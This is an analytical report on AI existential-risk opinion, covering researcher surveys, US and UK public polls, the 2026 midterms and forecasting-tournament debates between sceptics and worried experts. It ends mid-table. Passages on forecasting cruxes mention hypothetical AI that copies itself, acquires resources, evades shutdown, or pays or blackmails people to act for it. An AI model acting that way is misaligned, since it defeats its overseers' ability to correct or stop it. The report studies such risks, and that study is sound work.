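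Existential risk came sixteenth, with roughly 126 people. That is a small share of the whole sample, but no worry dominated, and the most common one had only about three times as many. Privacy got 4.0% and environmental damage 1.3%. More researchers probably care about privacy than that figure suggests, because when respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the top three.

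More researchers named hype as their biggest concern about AI than named existential risk. One of those who named hype complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, as if we lived in a science-fiction film.

These differences correlated with expectations about AGI. Among respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. Expecting AGI seems to be close to a precondition for worrying about existential risk or alignment, but the great majority of those who expected AGI named something else.

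O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. That fits poorly with another of their results, in which 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so some respondents may have had a modest system in mind. Still, a person can expect very powerful AI eventually and worry most about fraud in the meantime, so the worry people name first is weak evidence of what they expect in the long run.

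Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to support rapid development and also more likely to name existential risk. These findings are compatible because only about one in twenty of that group named existential risk.

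### Where existential risk ends and other worries begin

The category is small, so the result depends heavily on which answers the coders put in related categories instead. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper gives no measure of how often a second person sorting the same answers independently would have agreed with her.

The UCL team's example for existential risk is clear-cut: "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". But one respondent wrote about AI making more and more high-stakes decisions without anyone knowing whether it is aligned with our interests. That is a step in the standard argument for existential risk, and the team put it under alignment and control. Another warned that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team put under safety. A third feared the eventual disempowerment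 of humans as AI systems become more capable, and the team gave this a separate category. In ESPAI, a single question covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the third response would probably have counted there as the same worry as extinction.

Existential risk and the four categories closest to it add up to 12%. The share of people who had something like an existential catastrophe in mind must be lower, because some answers fell into two of these categories and others weren't about catastrophe at all. One answer under "advanced AI", for example, called AGI the most interesting topic. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. A reasonable estimate is that between 3% and 12% put loss of control or something close to it first.

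Catastrophic misuse is harder to classify. Nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and Karanam found that few of them described a specific case. A person who wrote that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands" might have been thinking of students cheating in exams or of terrorists designing a virus. A virus that killed everyone would count as extinction under ESPAI's plain question, but the UCL coders could only classify the answer as misuse. One respondent in the malicious-use category did say explicitly that the danger was people, not a rogue superintelligence. Most of these answers probably referred to ordinary harms, but they are too vague to say how many did.

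### Why the response rate is both 7.6% and 4%

O’Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, whereas Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, gives it as 4%. Both figures are right, because they describe different stages of the same survey:

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
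| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The UCL team used a standard definition that counts unfinished questionnaires as responses. Grace's figure matches the number of responses analysed, so it is more useful for judging the results. People whose answers weren't analysed can't make those results more representative.

The team analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. This excluded a surprisingly large share of the completed questionnaires, a fifth, and the paper doesn't explain why so many people finished without clicking "yes".

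The fairest way to compare the two surveys' response rates is to count the people who reached the end. About 14% of the people contacted for ESPAI in 2023 reached the last question, compared with 5.3% who completed the UCL survey. Of those who started, 30% dropped out of the UCL survey and 5% dropped out of ESPAI.

### Two other surveys about risks and benefits

*Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) reports a survey of AI scientists from March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Luye Bao wrote to 29,655 researchers at American institutions who had published AI research between 2010 and 2020, and 2,352 completed at least 80% of the questionnaire, a response rate of 8%. O’Donovan and colleagues call their own response rate similar, but Bao’s count was stricter than theirs, and the closest equivalent in their survey is the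 5.3% who completed it.

O'Donovan and colleagues report the results of a survey that Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published in 2025. Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, and harms, such as giving some people too much power and displacing workers. A statistical method then grouped respondents who gave similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% saw high benefits and low risks, while 9.5% saw high risks and low benefits. Almost everyone else, 28.8%, gave middling answers on both.

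The 40.9% figure looks solid, since this group's share was already 41% in the dissertation. The other groups' shares changed much more. In the dissertation, 21% saw mainly risks, more than twice the published share, and only 9% gave middling answers. The boundaries between groups evidently depend a good deal on the analysis.

Bao's list of harms did not include extinction or loss of control of AI, so the 40.9% figure does not measure how many scientists worry about existential risk. The result does show that the same people often expect both great benefits and serious harm, as they did in ESPAI. Even the group that saw mainly benefits tended to agree that AI would have unintended consequences, averaging 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5.

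The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds were in academia and a fifth were students. The finding that attracted the most attention was that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder covered it in an article titled *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

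The 76% figure is about whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough to reach AGI. It doesn't measure whether respondents thought AGI would be dangerous or far away. Someone can doubt that larger versions will be enough and still expect a new method to work soon, which is also why the 76% is consistent with the 51% in the UCL survey who called AGI inevitable. Respondents answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

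The AAAI sample is small, and most results come from only part of it because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns readers about this self-selection, and only 36% of respondents chose its topic. Judging by the percentages, about 160 people answered the questions on ethics and safety. Of these, 75% picked misinformation as one of the most pressing ethical challenges and 59% picked privacy.

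In the UCL survey, where respondents could name only one worry, just 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy. That limit gives every worry a small share, even the common ones that get large majorities when people can choose several. Researchers' concerns surely differed less between surveys than the percentages did.

### How 3% and 5% fit together

A hypothetical computer-vision researcher takes part in both surveys. She thinks people will probably keep AI under control, so she answers ESPAI's plain question by giving extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5% chance. She also thinks it almost certain that fake videos will disrupt elections within a few years, and she has seen people use methods like her own to make such videos. When the UCL team asks for the one thing that worries her most, she writes "fake videos", and the coder files her answer under misinformation.

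A researcher could give the median answer to ESPAI and also be among the roughly 97% of respondents to the UCL survey who did not name existential risk. She could answer both surveys honestly without changing her mind.

The median probability researchers give to an existential catastrophe is a poor guide to how many name it as their top worry, and vice versa. If every researcher gave it a 5% chance but worried more about something else, the median would be 5% and nobody would name it first. If 3.4% of researchers were certain it would happen and named it first, while everyone else gave it no chance, the UCL result would be unchanged but the median would be zero.

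There is good evidence that many AI researchers worry about harms other than extinction. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues found that more than half of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

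Many researchers seem to give catastrophe a high probability but worry more about something else. One in ten ESPAI respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 25% or more. If the UCL respondents held similar views, at most about a third of those with such high estimates can have named existential risk first, though some of the others may have given answers in related categories, and the two samples differ.

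One could even argue that the imagined researcher should have named extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of everyone dying comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than fake videos are likely to cause. Someone worried about extinction could say that she hasn't taken in what her own estimate means, while a sceptic could say that her 5% only meant "probably not". People also tend to worry about what is close and familiar, and some researchers may avoid the subject out of professional habit. The AAAI panel writes that years of over-promising taught AI researchers to be careful about speculating on the future. These explanations all remain open because the two figures come from different surveys, so nobody can compare one person's probability with the same person's greatest worry.

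A fall in concern is a less likely explanation. Only about nine months separated the 2023 ESPAI from the UCL survey, and AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports that round, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which does not suggest that concern had fallen.

### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys like ESPAI asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and excludes people who would describe the risks differently. They cite sociological research which predicts that those closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed.

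A single number does conceal a lot. A respondent who writes 5% after years of thought looks the same as one who picked it in three seconds, and someone who thinks the question is meaningless has no good way to say so. The criticism that probabilities hide variety is weaker, because ESPAI's answers varied enormously and it was mainly the headlines that reduced them to 5%. The 3% figure likewise reduces the thousands of different answers in the UCL results to one number about a topic that few of them mentioned.

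Grace criticized the UCL team's sample in the AI Impacts FAQ, after the team had published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). She says the UCL method looks worse than ESPAI's in most relevant ways. Besides the low response rate and the excluded questionnaires, she objects that the team didn't make clear how it chose whom to invite and reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

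The 2026 paper largely answers the complaint about the invitations, since it describes the categories, the dates and the random selection. The complaint about non-response still stands. The team sent reminders but did not compare respondents with non-respondents, and the paper says only that "we can assume some self-selection bias". Overall, Grace has the stronger argument about the quality of the samples.

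Response bias could easily turn 3% into 2% or 5%, but the survey is very unlikely to have missed a large group of researchers who put extinction first. If 10% of everyone invited would have named existential risk first, they would have to have been only about a third as likely to respond as everyone else to make up 3.4% of the answers. That seems unlikely, since people who fear an AI catastrophe have an obvious reason to answer a survey about AI.

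The way people use the figure is a bigger problem. O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise existential risks", but the question was about what worries people most, and a person can think society should prioritise a risk that isn't their own greatest worry. The UCL survey is evidence that few researchers have extinction as their main worry and that their main worries vary widely, but not that the rest consider extinction impossible or unimportant.

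ESPAI, by contrast, can show that many researchers, when asked, see a real chance of catastrophe, but not that they think about it much or that it affects what they do. Bao's survey shows how views of AI's benefits combine with views of its social harms, and the AAAI survey shows what interested members of that association expected from current methods. Neither of these two surveys measured belief in existential risk.

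A single survey could close much of the gap by asking the same people both questions. The open question would come first, so that the one about probability doesn't prompt anyone to think of extinction. The survey would show how many researchers who give catastrophe a 25% chance still worry most about something else, and a follow-up question could ask them why.

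## What the general public thinks compared with researchers

Americans are much gloomier about AI than the people who work on it. The clearest comparison comes from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

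Pew recruits its panel of adults by randomly sampling home addresses and weights their answers to match the population. It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some of those conferences covered business, policy or ethics, so the experts are a more varied group than the machine-learning researchers in ESPAI.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
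| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
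| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI. Weighting could have changed the result, since 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with only 36% of female experts. Combined with the overall figure of 56%, these percentages imply that about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%.

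The public and experts differed most over what people stand to gain from AI and whether it will take their jobs. Experts were just as worried as the public about misinformation and bias. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

British figures show much the same pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the public by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. And 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

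Both groups, though, chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later, but those based in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest.

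### What people name without a prompt

Few people mention extinction unprompted. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025, in which 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words, the most common reason, at 27%, was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned the accuracy of information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses.

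Control is the closest of these to existential risk, and the 17% of that group who gave this answer are about 10% of all adults. Even that figure probably overstates how many had a catastrophe in mind. Pew's example answer is from a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI.

The public's share is therefore fairly close to the 3% to 12% of UCL respondents who put loss of control or something similar first, although Pew asked people for the reason behind their rating, not for their greatest worry.

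### Polls that mention the end of humanity

Many more people express concern when a pollster raises extinction directly. The polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023), and has repeated the question several times with almost identical wording. Results are available for November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), late 2024 (MarketingProfs) and last spring (YouGov, 2026).

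| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The 2026 figure has a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, so the dip in 2024 was probably real. YouGov found that concern had started to rise again between March and June 2025. By spring 2026 it had returned to its level of three years earlier, even though AI had become far more capable.

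People may be "concerned" about extinction because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible even though they think it is very unlikely. Asking how likely they think it is avoids this ambiguity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

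The highest figures come from September 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll that asked over 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance and 17% were "almost certain", while 22% thought the risk was very small or non-existent.

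These polls followed a month of alarming news. Landymore reports that a researcher had just left Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. The figures of 45% in April and 73% in September don't necessarily show that concern jumped between those months.

But much of that difference probably comes from the wording. People need less reason to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than to worry that it "will cause" the end of the human race. YouGov's own question also gave lower figures in September, when 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates were far more worried than either group, the national figure must have been well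 below 73%.

### Whether the public is more worried than researchers about extinction

None of these polls put the same question to researchers, so any comparison is indirect. In the 2023 ESPAI, one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 25% or more, so at most one in ten thought them more likely than not. If the 27% of voters in The Argument's poll meant "more likely than not", people who expect extremely bad outcomes are much more common among the public than among researchers.

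The two surveys should be compared with caution because they were taken more than two and a half years apart, and researchers' views may have changed. Some voters may also have used "likely" for any risk that seemed real to them. And many members of the public are sceptical. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 38% were not very or not at all concerned about AI ending the human race, and another 18% weren't sure.

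The polls give no sign that the worry comes mostly from people who know little about the technology. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. YouGov later asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and found 43% concerned among people who had ever worked in the technology industry and 41% overall. Self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, though, and most technology workers have never done AI research.

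Answers to these questions may not reflect settled beliefs. Android Central reported an October 2025 poll of 1,770 adults in which 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". In the same poll, most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. At least a tenth of the respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people could destroy humanity with AI that is no smarter than they are, but this is very different from the worried researchers' argument. Some respondents may also have agreed with whatever sounded plausible when they read it.

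### Concern without priority

People can be sincerely worried about an issue but rarely think about it. In early summer 2026, AI had low salience, meaning that it had little weight in people's minds when nobody had just asked them about it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction but didn't list it. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and did list AI. Among the few voters who put AI at the top of their list, roughly two thirds did not think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons.

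Extinction also ranks low among worries about AI itself. YouGov's spring 2026 survey included fifteen other possible harms, and each respondent saw ten of them. It found that 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions and 45% about the replacement of jobs. The reinforcement of social biases worried the fewest people of the fifteen, but 37% were still very concerned about it, about twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

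In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of such polls, one commenter argued that people asked about an unfamiliar idea give answers that "don't reflect real belief" and won't affect how they vote. Another largely agreed, but said the results indicate how concerned the public would be if the issue became more prominent.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, offers a precedent for the second view. Polls had long found that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how much ending it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the ruling fell. If he's right, weak opinions about AI could harden quickly after a disaster, and present polls are a poor guide to what people would then demand.

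General unease about AI has been high for years without making AI a leading issue. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Adults under 30 were the exception, with their share rising from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

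### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

By the autumn, AI had become a political issue. In October, 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The same week, a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations.

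Support for stopping AI development depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. Researchers may hold similar views, since more than half of those in the survey Sandle reported in November favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI.

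The campaign was mostly about local issues. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) described data centres as one of the most potent AI issues of the midterms. It cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% were opposed and 30% were neutral. Industry figures, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI.

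The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups calling for more AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

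A proposal that would once have seemed extreme also reached Congress in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason criticised it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill and the election results are evidence of what politicians and voters care about, but not of how dangerous AI is, since neither group has special knowledge of that.

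Concern about AI may also be becoming partisan. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share among liberals had risen by 19 points, while the share among conservatives had hardly changed. That month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

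Political differences in concern about AI are limited. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Clearer Thinking, which studied sixteen worries about AI, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern.

### What the polls mean for a worried researcher

A researcher whose colleagues dismiss the danger may be relieved to learn that most Americans say they share her concern. Many also want measures she probably supports. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

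But the public's reasons are often different from hers. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents harming humanity on their own. The argument that people could lose control of AI is mainly about the second concern. It also starts from the expectation that AI will outperform people at most intellectual work, which much of the public doesn't share. In YouGov's spring survey, only 28% expected AI to be better than professionals at scientific research in ten years, and 33% expected it to be worse. More than half thought AI already was, or was at least somewhat likely to become, more intelligent than people, but many of them were evidently thinking of a more distant future.

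The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll is therefore weak support for her in an argument with a sceptical colleague. Few of those people can have worked through the argument and found it sound, and the colleague could fairly reply that the public is also much more pessimistic than experts about AI and jobs. The figure may be more useful to her in politics, because people can support the same safety law for different reasons. Even there, she can't assume that they share her priorities, since a voter who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity may still choose a candidate because of electricity bills.

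## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates between sceptics and worried experts

People usually answer surveys within minutes and don't have to defend their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, had people with opposing views argue for four months and paid them to do it well. If they disagreed about AI mainly because they had never heard the other side's case, this should have brought their views closer together.

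### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within two years. The others were experts on particular threats, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or on existential risk in general. About 30 of these experts answered as AI experts.

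Participants first made forecasts alone, then compared them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next they joined mixed teams, and finally they read another team's work. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, each team also summarised its members' main arguments for and against.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that reached past 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and the best guessers got the highest scores. Good written explanations could also win prizes. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about distant questions, but it rewards them for predicting what others believe, even if the others are all wrong.

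The organisers counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
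| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

These are easy to confuse with the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause by 2100, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the any-cause figures as the AI figures at one point in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

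The AI experts' 3% is a little lower than the 5% median in ESPAI, but ESPAI's question also covered permanent disempowerment, so the two groups may not have disagreed.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1%, but when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only once, after the tournament, when they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks.

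### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and with money on offer for persuading others. In comments below the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One was in a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they remembered the details less well. Another couldn't remember ever having a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls instead. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

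Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. He doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months of discussion while also answering many other questions.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation, suggesting that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

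The overestimate is decent evidence that these participants misjudged their colleagues. Their mix of ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100 is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive decades from now would forecast the same way. The superforecasters didn't risk embarrassment over their 2100 forecasts either, so that explanation could apply just as well to them.

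The participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, thought extinction from AI by 2100 much less likely than their groups as a whole did. The median forecast was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts. This seems to favour the sceptics, although that fifth of the experts was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

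### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller and more intense project in response to the complaints about format. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The work later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

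The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and the institute found others through a wider search.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and most of them later questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

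By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%, so the two groups' estimates still didn't overlap.

Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited the response of governments and the public, as GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react. Only one cited something like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

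Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone is hard. The worried participants stressed that AI was progressing fast, that nobody knew how to align it and that competition would make companies careless. People can repeat an argument without fully appreciating why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

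The narrow definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI rules over billions of living people would not count. To test whether the groups disagreed only about whether a few people would survive, the institute also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the worried experts, so they also disagreed about the chance of mass death.

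### What would change their minds

The two groups came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would shift their estimates. The institute turned the best of them into forecasting questions and asked everyone how likely the event was, and what they would think of the long-run risk if it happened. A good crux needs both a real chance of happening and a large effect. Five of the questions show how differently the groups think:

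| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: sceptics | Chance of it: worried | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their own estimates have halved | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
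| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

All figures are medians, and the median person can differ from one question to another. The starting points for the last two columns are roughly 0.1% and 25%.

The event in the first row did most to bring the sides together. If METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation found such abilities, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried. The worried participants were split. Some thought the finding would mean danger was coming sooner, while others would be relieved that testers had caught it in time.

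Learning whether evaluators find the abilities by the end of 2030 still wouldn't settle much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, the worried participant goes up to 30.5%, the sceptic barely moves, and the gap grows to about 30 points. If they don't, the worried participant comes down to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. The second result is more likely, so on average the pair would end up about one point closer. Most of the convergence would come from worried people lowering their estimates after some uneventful years, and very little from sceptics raising theirs.

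For each group, the most informative event that could happen by 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. If the alignment researchers named in the question became much less worried, the worried participants' median estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. One wrote that these researchers seemed to think too differently for their change of mind to be a reason to follow. Questions like this move the groups further apart on average, because only one group reacts to the answer.

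Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. It made no difference to the median person on either side whether AI speeds up American economic growth to 4% a year by 2030, whether the issue becomes partisan or whether the government requires testing before release.

These results come from 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so they don't show how common either view is. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so the project mostly compared AI specialists with skilled generalists. It didn't show what would happen if worried researchers debated sceptics who build AI themselves, such as LeCun.

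### Whether they disagree about the near or the distant future

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

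The sceptics argued that businesses adopt new technology slowly, that robots would lag behind software, and that the last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, as had happened with self-driving cars. The worried participants replied that an AI could pay or blackmail people to act for it, and that AI would speed up its own development.

The institute then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI making life much worse for those who remained.

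| Median probability | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
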